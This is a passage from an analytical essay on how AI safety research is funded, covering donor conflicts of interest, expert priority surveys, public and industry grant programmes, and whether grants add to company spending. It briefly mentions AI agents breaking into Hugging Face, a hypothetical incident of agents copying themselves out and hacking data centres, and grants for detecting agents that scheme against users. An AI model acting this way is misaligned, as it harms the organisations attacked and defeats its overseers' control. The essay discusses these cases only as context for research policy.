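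Not every funder has these ties. The Astralis Foundation, which supports AI safety and governance work in Europe and Asia, accepts no money from major AI companies or their employees. It says it has well over a dozen donors, none of whom dominates.

### Promised money and money ready to spend

AI companies' founders and staff could soon become much larger donors than Moskovitz. Anthropic joined the stock market in November 2026 at a value of $1.5 trillion. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* reports that its seven founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the initial price. (Fortune (2026) describes the pledge as 80% of their wealth, which could be slightly more.)

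| Source | Promise or holding | Approximate value | When the money can be spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's founders | 80% of their equity | $112 billion | At least one founder planned to give within weeks of the listing |
| Anthropic's employees | Individual pledges and gifts | Unknown | Many can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027 |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | 5% of the company's shares | $75 billion | Anthropic has yet to explain in detail how the fund will work |
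| OpenAI Foundation | 26% of OpenAI | $130 billion | Now, though it has spent only a small part |

The value of the pledges could change quickly. In early 2026, when investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* estimated that the founders' pledges would be worth $37.8 billion. They are now worth about three times as much, but would lose value just as fast if the share price fell. Large shareholders also usually can't sell all their shares at once without lowering the price.

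Anthropic used to match some early employees' donations three to one, according to Olson's *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (2026). Olson also reports that the company won't use the Public Benefit Fund's shares for lobbying or political giving. The fund needed stockholders' approval when Anthropic announced it in October, according to Boston 25 News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans*. Anthropic said that roughly 20% of its shares would eventually go towards the "public good". The founders' pledges and the fund account for about 12.5%, so much of the rest presumably depends on employees.

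Most of this money may go to causes other than AI safety. Anthropic gave the effects of AI on jobs as one example of what its fund might address, and it says its own safety research will mostly continue inside the company. Its president, Daniela Amodei, has talked about supporting research on disease. But if the founders gave away 5% of the pledged shares each year and a tenth of that went to AI safety, the field would receive $560 million a year, more than half of what Coefficient expected to spend in 2026. The field would then depend less on Moskovitz and Tuna and more on people whose fortunes come from one AI company.

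The OpenAI Foundation is already giving money away, but slowly compared with its wealth. Its stake in OpenAI may be worth more than $130 billion, a figure based on a valuation of only $500 billion for the whole company. Manifund cites a report that by late September 2026 the foundation had approved over $750 million of grants and paid out nearly $200 million. Those figures cover all its programmes, including medical research. In June it said it was finalising more than $130 million of grants for "AI resilience", which covers protection against biological and computer attacks, the safety of AI models, and AI's effects on young people.

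### Whether these ties affect research

Critics fear that donors who own shares in AI companies will prefer safety work that doesn't threaten those companies. One person quoted by Transformer predicted that such donors would be "hesitant to bite the hand that feeds them". They might fund better monitoring, for example, but not a campaign for a law that would stop companies building more powerful models. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient of refusing to fund her organisation "because they serve Anthropic's interests". Coefficient is also Transformer's main funder, a conflict of interest that Transformer discloses.

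Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic and is married to Daniela Amodei. He led work on a new version of Anthropic's safety policy, which asks for outside reviewers with no financial interest in the company. He has pointed out that Anthropic's employees could become major donors to the kinds of non-profits that might do the reviewing. A reviewer with no Anthropic shares could therefore still worry about upsetting donors who work there.

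Stan (2026) makes a similar point about the whole field in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI both go public. Independent scrutiny of AI companies would then depend partly on those companies' market value. Donors might have the least to spend after a disaster that lowered share prices, when outside researchers would probably be most needed.

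Coefficient's refusal to fund a campaign may have other explanations. Luke Muehlhauser, who has worked on AI there for many years, gives his own view in *lukeprog's quick takes*. He thinks people who expect superintelligent AI to kill everyone should say so loudly, and he sees a lack of political will as the greatest obstacle. But he believes public argument has limited effect while the evidence is unclear, and he credits most concrete progress to quieter work, such as government AI institutes, export controls on chips and companies' own safety policies. Someone with these views might decline to fund a protest group for reasons unrelated to Anthropic.

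This doesn't fully answer the critics. A donor who thinks safety-minded companies are the best hope may both invest in Anthropic and prefer to fund researchers who cooperate with companies. As with the heart drugs, shared beliefs could then favour one kind of research without the money changing anybody's mind.

Donors with ties to Anthropic have also funded work that AI companies might dislike. Coefficient funds Redwood, whose chief scientist helped investigate how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, though OpenAI had invited the investigation and is Anthropic's main rival. Tallinn's priorities for SFF are stronger evidence of independence from Anthropic. They include speed limits on AI development, legal liability for harm, and off-switches, and limits on AI development would presumably restrict Anthropic too.

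Funders can also restrict work for reasons unrelated to any investment, as SFF's 2026 round shows. The organisation that runs SFF's rounds declined to arrange some grants that evaluators had recommended. It says it doesn't want to support work that would foreseeably "inflame and coarsen" public debate about AI. This rule seems more likely to affect campaigners than technical researchers. In October SFF withdrew a grant recommendation for John Wentworth, who wrote the essay on the streetlight effect. It cited public statements he had made that it found objectionable, not his research.

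Nobody has documented a case in which a donor's stake in an AI company changed the topic of a safety grant. This is weak evidence that it never happens, because funders rarely publish the proposals they reject. Coefficient could let an outside researcher check for this by comparing its decisions on similar proposals, some of which would create problems for Anthropic and some for its competitors.

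The conflict is most direct at the OpenAI Foundation. Its wealth depends on OpenAI, it can appoint the company's board, and OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba runs its work on AI resilience. Much of that work concerns attacks by people using AI, though it also includes the safety of the models themselves. Safety researchers can't apply to the foundation for grants. It had published no list of its resilience grants by November, so outsiders couldn't tell whether any would fund independent scrutiny of OpenAI.

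## How to tell a distortion from a reasonable division of labour

Universities, companies and donors all have limited money and staff, so they can hardly avoid favouring some problems over others. To show that the result is a distortion, a critic has to say how researchers should be divided among problems.

### A rule for dividing researchers

Suppose problem i has importance Vᵢ, and nᵢ researchers working on it make progress fᵢ(nᵢ). The whole field's work is then worth

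V₁f₁(n₁) + V₂f₂(n₂) + …

If each extra researcher on a problem adds less than the one before, this total is greatest when

Vᵢ × fᵢ′(nᵢ) is equal for all problems that anyone works on

where fᵢ′(nᵢ) is the extra progress from one more researcher. If these values differed, someone could move to a problem where they would add more, and the total would rise. A problem should get nobody only if even its first researcher would add less than people do elsewhere.

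Suppose 90 researchers work on problem A and 10 on problem B, and progress on each grows with the square root of the number of people, so four times as many people make twice as much progress. One more person on a problem then adds about V/(2√n), where n is the number of people already working on it and V is how much progress on it matters.

| Importance of A | Importance of B | Value of one more person on A | Value of one more person on B | Best split | Value lost with 90 and 10 |
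|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 90 and 10 | None |
| 1 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 50 and 50 | 11% |
| 1 | 3 | 0.05 | 0.47 | 10 and 90 | 40% |

The same 9-to-1 split is exactly right if A is three times as important as B, but badly wrong if the reverse is true. It would also be right if the two problems were equally important but the same number of people made three times as much progress on A. Counting papers gives a rough idea of how many people work on each problem (n), but not of how important the problem is (V) or how much progress a given number of people would make on it (f).

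The rule can fail if a problem needs many people before work on it makes any progress. Suppose A has importance 1, as in the last two rows, but work on B is worth 0 with fewer than 30 people and 10 with 30 or more. An eleventh person on B would add nothing, so under the rule there is no reason to move anyone. But moving 20 people from A to B would lose about 1.1 on A and gain 10 on B. A funder that assesses small grants one at a time could reasonably reject every proposal on B and miss a very good programme.

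### Three ideas of what matters

Critics of the field disagree mostly about V. Some, like Wentworth, judge research by whether it will help with future misaligned systems. Strauss and colleagues care about harm from products companies have already released. Chalkidis and Søgaard focus on people's thinking and mental health. They argue that priorities should reflect how people use AI systems, and cite estimates that more than a billion people use them.

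All three groups could object that 31 of the 80 company papers are about human feedback. Someone worried about deceptive alignment can say that raters won't notice a model hiding its aims. Someone worried about current products can say that companies should spend less time on training and more on studying what happens after release. Someone worried about dependence can say that rewarding answers people like may make chatbots harder to stop using. Chalkidis and Søgaard want developers to encourage users to disengage, but see no obvious commercial reason for companies to do so. These critics might all agree to move researchers away from human feedback, but they would disagree about what those researchers should study instead.

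Suppose a field has 100 people, with 45 working on misalignment, 45 on harm from current products and 10 on mental health, and the same square-root returns as before. Each problem has a critic who thinks it is three times as important as either of the others, and who therefore wants 82 people on it and nine on each of the others. All three critics can honestly complain of neglect, but giving each problem the 82 people its critic wants would take 246 people. Hiring more researchers wouldn't end the argument, because each critic would still want 82% of the field.

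Evidence could narrow some of these differences. If chatbots deprived each of a billion users of the equivalent of one day of healthy life, the total loss would be about 2.7 million years. A 1% chance of a disaster that killed seven million people with 40 years left to live would have about the same expected loss. Researchers could learn more about the size of the everyday harm, and perhaps about the chance of disaster. They would still have to judge whether many small losses can add up to something as bad as mass death, because experiments can't settle that question.

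Delaney and colleagues chose not to assess how promising each research approach is or which institutions are best placed to pursue it. So when they report that companies published little on a topic, they are not claiming that companies should have published more.

Where a critic looks for papers also affects which topics seem neglected. In the collection that Silva and Oduro studied, 76.5% of the papers came from machine-learning conferences and only 2.5% from conferences on ethics and society. A topic could be common at the ethics conferences and still make up a small share of the total.

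### Asking experts which research to fund

In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) tried to rank technical research areas by asking specialists. They did the work for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, the think tank that also published Delaney and colleagues' study. They invited 515 researchers, mainly people who had published in those areas, and 53 took part between December 2024 and March 2025. About half of those who gave their background worked in universities, and 84% specialised in machine learning or computer science.

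The survey covered 105 research areas, grouped into categories. The specialists chose the categories they knew about and rated areas within them from 1 to 5 for importance and tractability. The importance rating was how far they agreed that solving an area's main problems, and using the solutions, would significantly reduce the risk of AI causing more than 100 deaths or $10 billion of damage. The tractability rating was how far they agreed that another $10 million over two years would bring "significant, measurable advancements". O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two average ratings. The result is a rough version of V × f′ because the tractability rating was about the effect of additional money.

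| Rank | Research area | Importance | Tractability | Score | People who rated it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Predicting what abilities larger models will gain | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 | 3 or 4 |
| 2 | Testing for abilities useful for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.22 | 3 |
| 3 | Testing for deception, scheming and persuasion | 4.75 | 4.25 | 20.19 | 4 |
| 4 | Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 | 9 |
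| 5 | Testing for hacking ability | 4.50 | 4.25 | 19.13 | 4 |
| 7 | Measuring interactions between AI systems | 4.43 | 4.14 | 18.35 | 7 |
| 15 | Controlling models that may be misaligned | 4.00 | 4.25 | 17.00 | 4 |

These scores would be about equal in a field that divided its effort well, because researchers would have moved into the promising areas until those areas were no better than the rest. The specialists instead put the theory of machine learning near the bottom and testing and monitoring near the top. They also gave high ratings to control and to interactions between AI systems, and Delaney and colleagues had found no company papers on either. This is some evidence of a distortion.

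Nine of the top 15 areas in the ranking involve evaluating, detecting or monitoring harms, so Open Philanthropy's criticised decision to spend heavily on benchmarks in 2024 was roughly in line with what these specialists recommended a few months later.

But each score comes from very few people. If a fourth person had given the top area a 3 for importance, it would have dropped to joint fourth. O'Brien and colleagues left 29 areas out of the ranking because fewer than three people had rated them. They meant to list only areas that averaged at least 4 for both importance and tractability, but two of the 15 they listed fell short on tractability. They advise treating the results as one piece of evidence among many.

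The specialists were also rating areas close to their own work, and some might hope to receive the extra $10 million. If the field already favours whatever is easy to measure, the word "measurable" in the question could bias the ratings the same way. Average ratings of 5 for one area and 4 for another don't show whether the first is slightly more important or a hundred times more important.

Eliciting latent knowledge, the problem that Wentworth's imaginary Alice gave up on, averaged 4.25 for importance and 3.25 for tractability. Wentworth could cite its importance score as a reason to put more people on it, and his critic could cite its tractability score as a reason not to. The gap was larger for controlling access to models, which averaged 4.75 for importance and 2.75 for tractability. O'Brien and colleagues think areas like these may need bigger and longer programmes. If so, funders would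 go wrong by judging one small grant at a time.

O'Brien and colleagues deliberately left out governance and the social effects of AI, so their ranking can't help anyone compare deskilling with deception.

### Asking experts which risks are worst

A later and much larger survey did include such risks. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) questioned 272 experts in three rounds in late 2025. The experts rated, on a scale from 1 to 5, how severe the harm from each of 24 risks would probably be over the next five years. After each round, they could read one another's anonymous reasons and change their answers.

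The five highest averages were for dangerous capabilities, competition between developers, weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, and false information. They ranged only from 3.44 to 3.49, so their order means very little. False information is also one of the two most common safety topics at AI conferences, and its place among the five suggests that researchers may have better reasons to study it than the ease of publishing.

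The experts agreed much less when Saeri and colleagues asked each of them to name the three risks that concerned them most. Only 26.8% chose the top risk, weapons and cyberattacks. "Overreliance and unsafe use", probably the closest category to the worries of Chalkidis and Søgaard, ranked 8th out of 24 for concern and 20th for severity. The rankings may differ partly because experts rated severity only for risks they specialised in, but chose their three concerns from the full list. The severity scale may also have missed things that people care about. The survey can therefore be used to support or dispute the claim that the field neglects overreliance, depending on which ranking is cited.

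A funder who knows which risks are worst still doesn't know where another researcher would help most. Saeri and colleagues came a little closer to answering this by asking experts what would happen if governments and organisations took practical, cost-effective precautions. The experts thought these precautions would cut the chance of a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities from 21.5% to 12%, and from competition between developers from 16.6% to 7%. But risks that started higher had further to fall, and many of the precautions would presumably be laws or company policies rather than research.

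Other groups have looked for points of broad agreement without ranking everything. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) came out of a meeting of more than 100 people from 11 countries, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) updated it with help from prominent researchers such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. O'Brien and colleagues point out that the first one didn't rank research directions. A ranking is much harder to agree on than a list when some topics would have to lose money to pay for others.

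*AI Security Priorities* (2026) took an approach that is more useful to a funder. More than 20 experts picked the ten most important priorities and, separately, the ten most cost-effective. But they considered only AI security, so they didn't have to choose between the very different harms that the critics disagree about.

### What would show that incentives are responsible

Even if everyone agreed that the field was distorted, the cause might be a shared mistaken belief about which problems matter, rather than incentives. To attribute the distortion to a reward, one would want a case where the reward changed but the problems didn't, and a similar group of researchers whose rewards stayed the same. One would also need to follow individual researchers to see whether they switched topics or left the field.

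Nobody seems to have published a study like this about AI safety topics, though there have been some good opportunities.

One was the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in November 2022. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had funded the FTX Future Fund, a major new donor to AI safety. Fortune's *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (2022) quotes the resignation letter in which the staff wrote that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its grant commitments. According to *How FTX's Collapse Impacts AI*, FTX had given or promised over $530 million to more than 70 AI-related organisations. Anthropic received $500 million of this, and the Future Fund had earmarked $30 million for AI safety. *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety* estimates that the fund's collapse removed several hundred million dollars a year of expected funding.

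FTX's collapse is a good natural experiment because it had nothing to do with what its grantees were studying. Someone could compare the later work of researchers who lost FTX grants with that of similar researchers who had other funders. But OpenAI released ChatGPT about three weeks after the Future Fund's staff resigned, and that changed what almost everyone in the field wanted to study. Other donors may also have replaced the lost funding for the best projects. Only $30 million was earmarked, so there may be too few affected researchers for a clear answer.

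### Evidence from other sciences

In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) used data from the US National Institutes of Health to study how much funding it takes to get scientists to change topic, and found that even small changes required a lot of money. In LSE's *Scientist led or mission oriented* (2019), he estimated that a 30% change in a scientist's work required roughly $4 million of expected funding. If AI researchers were equally reluctant, many of the grants in Open Philanthropy's 2025 call would have been too small to attract people who weren't already working on similar topics. But a biologist with a specialised laboratory presumably finds it harder to change topic than a doctoral student with a laptop.

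Targeted grants can still change what researchers study. Popp, Gregoire-Zawilski and colleagues (2026), in *Government Funding and the Direction of Academic Energy Research*, compared scientists who won US government energy grants with similar scientists who didn't. The winners' papers moved closer to the topic of the grant. The effect was largest for a programme that aimed to attract newcomers to clean energy, and smaller for general calls. So a funder that wants more work on a neglected failure mechanism should probably name that mechanism in its call for proposals.

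Scientists may abandon a topic more readily than they take one up. In February 2025 US agencies, including the National Science Foundation (NSF), began checking grants for words such as "diversity" and "climate change". In *Science under Threat?*, Rohner, Vanden Eynde and Widmer (2026) used 14,412 economics working papers from before and after the change to compare universities that rely heavily on the NSF with ones that don't. At the reliant universities, the chance that a paper's abstract used a flagged word in connection with gender, race or the environment fell by 7.5 percentage points relative to the other universities. Papers that acknowledged NSF money didn't drive the fall, which suggests that economists were protecting their chances of future funding.

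The study by Rohner and colleagues is strong evidence that researchers respond to career incentives. It uses working papers, so journal reviewers didn't cause the change. But a government threat is harsher than a conference's preference for benchmarks. Some economists may also have reworded their papers without changing the subject, although the full texts gave similar results.

The same policy may have created a natural experiment in AI. IBJ's *Federal science cuts roil university labs* reports that the NSF cancelled grants for research on using AI tools to reduce bias in medical information and on helping people detect deepfakes. A researcher could follow the scientists who lost these grants and see whether they moved to safety topics that the government still supported.

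### When researchers change employers

People who move from a university to a company face new rewards almost immediately. But companies choose whom to hire, so the people who move may already have differed from those who stayed. Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026), in *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, partly solved this problem with data from the ICLR conference, which publishes its reviews of accepted and rejected papers. They compared authors whose papers received similar ratings and found that an acceptance raised the chance of joining a top technology company by 2 to 6 percentage points over the next one to three years.

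They also followed researchers for five years after a move. Those who joined top companies published 46% fewer AI papers and 65% fewer papers in the rest of computer science than those who took tenure-track university posts. AI therefore made up a larger share of what they published. Either their interests had changed or their employers released only some of their work. *Attention and Money Is All You Need*, which tracked 42,000 AI researchers, also found that people who moved to industry published less but took out more patents.

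None of this shows a change in safety topics, because Miserocchi and colleagues compared AI with other computer science. They counted only Alphabet, Meta, Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and IBM as top companies, which leaves out researchers who joined OpenAI or Anthropic. But someone could reuse the method by sorting researchers' papers by failure mechanism.

In interviews for *Corporate Disruption in the Science of Machine Learning* (2016), many researchers who had moved to industry said that their type of research stayed basically the same. They may not have noticed gradual changes, and the interviews are a decade old. If the researchers were right, companies shaped the research done there mostly by choosing whom to hire, much as drug companies did with Morganroth.

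### Three innocent explanations

Some of the imbalance may have causes other than bad incentives. The simplest possible cause is that researchers have looked at a problem and can't see how to make progress on it. The expert ratings fit this explanation for eliciting latent knowledge, but not for interactions between AI systems. Specialists rated the tractability of the three highest-ranked areas in the latter topic between 3.86 and 4.14, about as high as many areas that companies studied a lot. Delaney and colleagues' search missed some work on the topic, which may partly explain the mismatch between these ratings and the amount of research they found.

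Comparative advantage could explain why one kind of employer ignores a problem. Suppose a company's team could complete six safety tests or three studies of deskilling in a year, and a university's team could complete one test or two studies. The company is better at both, but it gives up two tests for each study it does, while the university gives up only half a test. The company should therefore concentrate on testing and leave most of the deskilling studies to the university. Some of the industry researchers interviewed in 2016 similarly thought academics should work on things that don't interest business.

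Comparative advantage can excuse a gap in companies' research only if somebody else fills it. Strauss and colleagues found that nobody in their study had filled the gap on chatbot addiction, where companies probably have the advantage because they hold the conversation logs. Comparative advantage is a better defence of companies' testing for deception, which often requires access to a model's internal computations. It is a weaker defence of the large amount of mechanistic interpretability research that companies have published, because Delaney and colleagues suggest that universities might be especially well suited to that work.

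The remaining explanation is that researchers had nothing suitable to study until recently. Before models could recognise tests, researchers couldn't learn much about how models behave when they recognise one. In terms of the rule, f′ was close to zero, so it made sense to work on something else. The company papers that Delaney and colleagues counted end in July 2024, two years before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Long-term effects on users were also hard to study before many people used chatbots, but this explanation is weaker now that ChatGPT has been available for nearly four years.

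Waiting may leave too little time to study a problem that takes years to understand, since the first systems useful for studying it may arrive shortly before the dangerous ones. Some early work on poorly suited systems can therefore be worthwhile even if most researchers should wait.

OpenAI may have only now become interested in how its agents influence one another because it lacked suitable systems or because it lacked a commercial reason. The break-in provided both at once, so the timing doesn't show which mattered. University researchers would be a better test because they don't lose customers when agents misbehave. If they also start studying the topic in the next year or two, the lack of systems probably explains much of the delay. If only companies do, commercial incentives become the more likely explanation, provided that academics could get access to similar agents.

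## Independent and public funders as a remedy

If companies, conferences and a few large donors steer researchers away from some problems, other funders could pay people to work on them. Delaney and Guest, in *AI Companies' Safety Research Leaves Important Gaps*, want governments and philanthropists to do this. But a new funder doesn't automatically help, and in Holman and Bruner's simulation of drug research, one kind of independent funder made matters worse.

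### Three kinds of independence

- Money: whether any of it comes from AI companies, or from a donor who already dominates the field.
- Choice: who writes the call for proposals and picks the winners.
- Access: whether the researchers need a company's models, data or goodwill.

A grant can be independent of AI companies in some ways but not others. A government might pay for a study of how a chatbot affects teenagers and let academics design it, but the academics would still need the company's conversation logs. A company can also pay for research and leave every decision about it to others.

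| Programme | Size | Technology companies that contribute | Money from Moskovitz and Tuna | Who chooses the projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project (UK) | Over £27m | OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services | None listed | AISI |
| Safeguarded AI (UK) | £59m | None listed | None listed | ARIA, a government research agency |
| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems (US) | $20m planned | None listed | $5m | National Science Foundation |
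| AI Safety Fund | Over $10m | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft | None listed | The companies' own industry body, since 2025 |
| Lightcone Commons | About $45m in its first round | None listed | About $5m planned | Outside evaluators advise the donors |

### Public money in Britain

UK AISI set up the Alignment Project in 2025 to fund research on misaligned systems. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* reports that the first round paid for more than 60 projects, with grants of £50,000 to £1 million. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* gives the fund two goals: to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even if they try to, and to design systems that don't try. The first goal covers control, on which Delaney and colleagues found no company papers in 2024.

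OpenAI supplied £5.6 million, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. That is about a fifth of the total. BusinessToday's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* quotes the company's assurance that its money doesn't influence how AISI selects projects. This is believable for the first round, because OpenAI announced its contribution the day before the government announced the first grants. In a later round, AISI would know which contributors it needed to please. Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost* lists the computer scientist Zico Kolter, who joined OpenAI's board in 2024, as a member of the fund's advisory board.

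OpenAI gives a good reason for contributing to the fund, which is to have outside teams explore ideas that "may not align neatly with any one organisation's roadmap". The fund is also open to economists, cryptographers and cognitive scientists, whom companies would be less likely to hire for safety work.

A bigger problem for researchers may be that the fund might not last. In February 2026 the government promised a second round that summer. UK AISI now says it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants. A professor can't easily take on a doctoral student for four years with money from a fund that may run only once.

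The other large British programme, Safeguarded AI, belongs to the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds ambitious projects that it thinks wouldn't happen otherwise. The original 2024 plan was to prove mathematically that an AI system was safe for a particular job, such as balancing an electricity grid. ARIA hoped this would persuade governments to let powerful AI operate only with such checks in place.

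Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI* that the plan changed in 2026 because AI had advanced faster than expected and a timely international agreement on these checks had become less likely. ARIA moved £18 million from adapting AI models to building software tools for proofs. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the agency has also cancelled a second round of projects on physical systems and will concentrate on cybersecurity. Existing projects will finish as planned, and the programme ends in 2027.

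The new plan may well be better, because software that provably lacks certain flaws is harder for criminals and misaligned agents alike to break into. But it won't help anyone find out why an agent attacks. Public funders can also be independent of companies and still commit heavily to one theory. Applicants for the cancelled round lost their chance because the agency's expectations about the future changed, for reasons unrelated to any company.

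Most of the newer British funding is for other problems. In October 2026 the government set out about £600 million, the largest share of which will go to biosecurity, according to Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic are offering the initiative up to £200 million in model credits. Researchers who rely on these credits will depend on the two companies even though the government pays their salaries.

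Nvidia, which makes the chips that most AI developers use, has promised British safety researchers computing power that it values at $250 million over five years. CNA's *Nvidia pledges $250 million to UK AI safety research* puts this at $50 million a year, more than the first round of the Alignment Project. Nvidia says most of it will support the wider research community. Nvidia has no chatbot to protect, but free computing power makes some topics more attractive to study. Researchers training model organisms can use a lot of it, while those following students for two years to see whether their essay writing gets worse mostly need money for staff.

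### Public money in the United States

In 2023 the National Science Foundation (NSF) invited proposals for a programme called Safe Learning-Enabled Systems. Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant towards it, a quarter of the planned total. According to NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), Open Philanthropy could watch the reviews and read the proposals, but NSF chose which ones to fund. The programme was still built on goals that the two organisations shared.

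NSF excluded projects that would improve safety mainly by making a system better at standard tasks, which directly addresses the problem of capability gains presented as safety research. It also excluded defences against attackers, and required applicants to state their safety guarantees precisely and test them. These rules suit a driverless car better than a model that might have hidden aims, although NSF mentioned systems that competently pursue the wrong objective.

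NSF later announced $10.9 million of awards. It has since archived the call and started a programme, AI Forge, with the Pentagon's research agency DARPA. AI Forge funds university research on interpretability, control and robustness against attackers, three topics the White House had named as priorities. GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* lists a fourth topic for the second round of grants: how to justify trust in a system as conditions change.

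AI Forge is less independent in how it chooses projects. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) drew its list of problems partly from a workshop with eight leading AI companies, and according to NSF's *AI Forge*, a forum of companies, universities and government will pick and manage the projects. DARPA argues that industry neglects these problems because they have no immediate commercial payoff. This claim is doubtful for the topics as a whole, since interpretability was already the second most common subject of company safety papers and OpenAI now spends heavily on control. It is more plausible for specific military needs, such as stopping an agent from leaking secrets between databases with different classification levels.

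In return, universities would get access to the most capable models and the computing power to study them, which few academics have. By late August 2026 the programme had 129 participating institutions but no active projects, according to GovSignals' *About AI Forge*.

### A fund that the companies pay for

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, and in 2023 they helped set up its AI Safety Fund. Jaan Tallinn, Schmidt Sciences and two other foundations also contributed money. At first an outside non-profit, the Meridian Institute, administered the fund. Meridian announced in 2025 that it was closing, and the Forum now manages the money itself, according to Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*.

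In December 2025 the AI Safety Fund announced 11 grants worth over $5 million, listed by title in the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. Most seem to concern biological threats or hacking. One is for detecting agents that scheme against their users, and two are about groups of interacting agents, which the companies had published little about. So companies also fund work on problems that don't embarrass them. But none of the titles mentions addiction, deskilling or other harm to ordinary users. The fund also appears to be winding down, with only some narrow projects still to come.

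### Giving the decision to more people

Regranting means giving several individuals their own budgets to award as grants. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) does this through Speculation Grants, its faster awards. About 40 people each have roughly $400,000 to $500,000 to give away, and Manifund puts their combined budget at about $20 million, up from $4 million when the scheme began. Manifund runs a similar scheme, and Lightcone Commons lets some people make immediate grants that are repaid from the next funding round.

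Adding independent funders mostly increases the number of people who can separately decide to back a proposal. Suppose one grant-maker has a 10% chance of backing a good but unusual proposal and a 2% chance of backing a bad one. If ten grant-makers decide separately and any one of them can fund it, the good proposal's chance rises to 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, and the bad one's to 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. This trade makes sense if the field's main problem is missing good ideas, but not if a funder is worried that a project might do active harm.

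The calculation assumes that the ten people judge independently. If they read the same essays and socialize together, a proposal that one of them rejects will probably fail with the rest. Lightcone Commons has 15 evaluators, including Richard Ngo and Oliver Habryka, who both think that alignment researchers helped to speed up AI, so critics of mainstream safety research have some influence over grants. But the evaluators come largely from one community, and much of the money still comes from Tallinn and Moskovitz.

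### Paying for work that companies would do anyway

A completely independent grant can still change very little if its additionality, the part of its effect that would not have happened without it, is low. For example, if a donor pays for a monitoring tool that OpenAI was about to build, the grant mainly saves OpenAI money.

One critic argued in September 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in, that grants for safety work can replace company spending instead of adding to it. On this view, a company does safety work until more of it would no longer help the business. When outsiders do some of that work first, the company does less, and the total hardly changes. The critic doesn't think this has wasted much money so far, because companies used to have little commercial reason to work on catastrophic risks. Now that misbehaving agents cost them money, they have more reason to do that work themselves,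 so grants are more likely to replace their spending.

The size of the effect depends on two things. Let p be the chance that a company would have done the work anyway, and s the share of the money it saves that it then spends on other safety work. A grant of G raises total safety spending by

G × [(1 − p) + p × s]

Suppose a donor can spend $1 million on either monitoring or a new theory of alignment, and that a company would otherwise have paid for the monitoring with 80% probability and the theory with 10% probability.

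| Share of savings the company spends on other safety work | Extra safety spending from the monitoring grant | Extra safety spending from the theory grant |
|---|---|---|
| None | $200,000 | $900,000 |
| A quarter | $400,000 | $925,000 |
| All | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |

If the company spends a quarter of its savings on safety, monitoring is the better choice only if each extra dollar there does at least 2.3 times as much good. If the company spends all of a fixed safety budget whatever the donor does, the donor can ignore the problem. The critic assumes that s, the share of its savings the company spends on safety, is close to zero, but gives no evidence about how companies respond to outside grants.

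Outside research can also lead companies to spend more, as Delaney and colleagues expected in the case of control. Redwood Research, which depends on donors, did much of the early work on control, and OpenAI now devotes computing power to monitoring its agents. The break-in is a more obvious cause of OpenAI's spending than Redwood's papers, but the company could act faster because some of the methods already existed. A grant that brings a safeguard forward by a year makes a difference for that year, even if the company would eventually have developed the safeguard itself.

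Company work and outside work may also differ in quality. A company could train a model until it passes a visible test without removing the cause of the failure, and the critic accepts that preventing this requires involving people who care about the underlying risk. The public also has less reason to trust a company's assurance that its own model is safe than the same finding from someone the company doesn't pay.

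The critic's second and more controversial argument is that research that prevents small failures removes some of the pressure to prevent large ones, because companies and governments take the danger more seriously when an AI system fails visibly. The critic hopes that such warning signs would make governments act, and would welcome more of them, even an incident in which agents copied themselves out of a company's computers and hacked several data centres before anyone contained them. The critic suggests funding political campaigns, ways to verify an international treaty, and ambitious alignment research, none of which makes small incidents much rarer.

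This argument relies on several uncertain steps. Such an incident would certainly harm its victims, but governments might respond badly, respond to a different problem, or not respond at all. CNA reports that scrutiny of AI safety has intensified since companies disclosed their agents' misbehavior, which supports part of the argument. Yet the largest share of Britain's new funding is for biosecurity, although the agents in these incidents were hacking computers.

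The critic also admits that the reasoning changes once AI systems could take over the world, because people might not be able to recover from a failure. Good control inside companies then becomes very important. Nobody knows when that point will come, and the critic thinks it could be soon, so a donor who deliberately neglected control research would be taking a considerable risk. The critic calls the whole argument a simplified model. It is a better reason to ask what companies are about to do than to hope for accidents.

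### How much money it takes to change a scientist's topic

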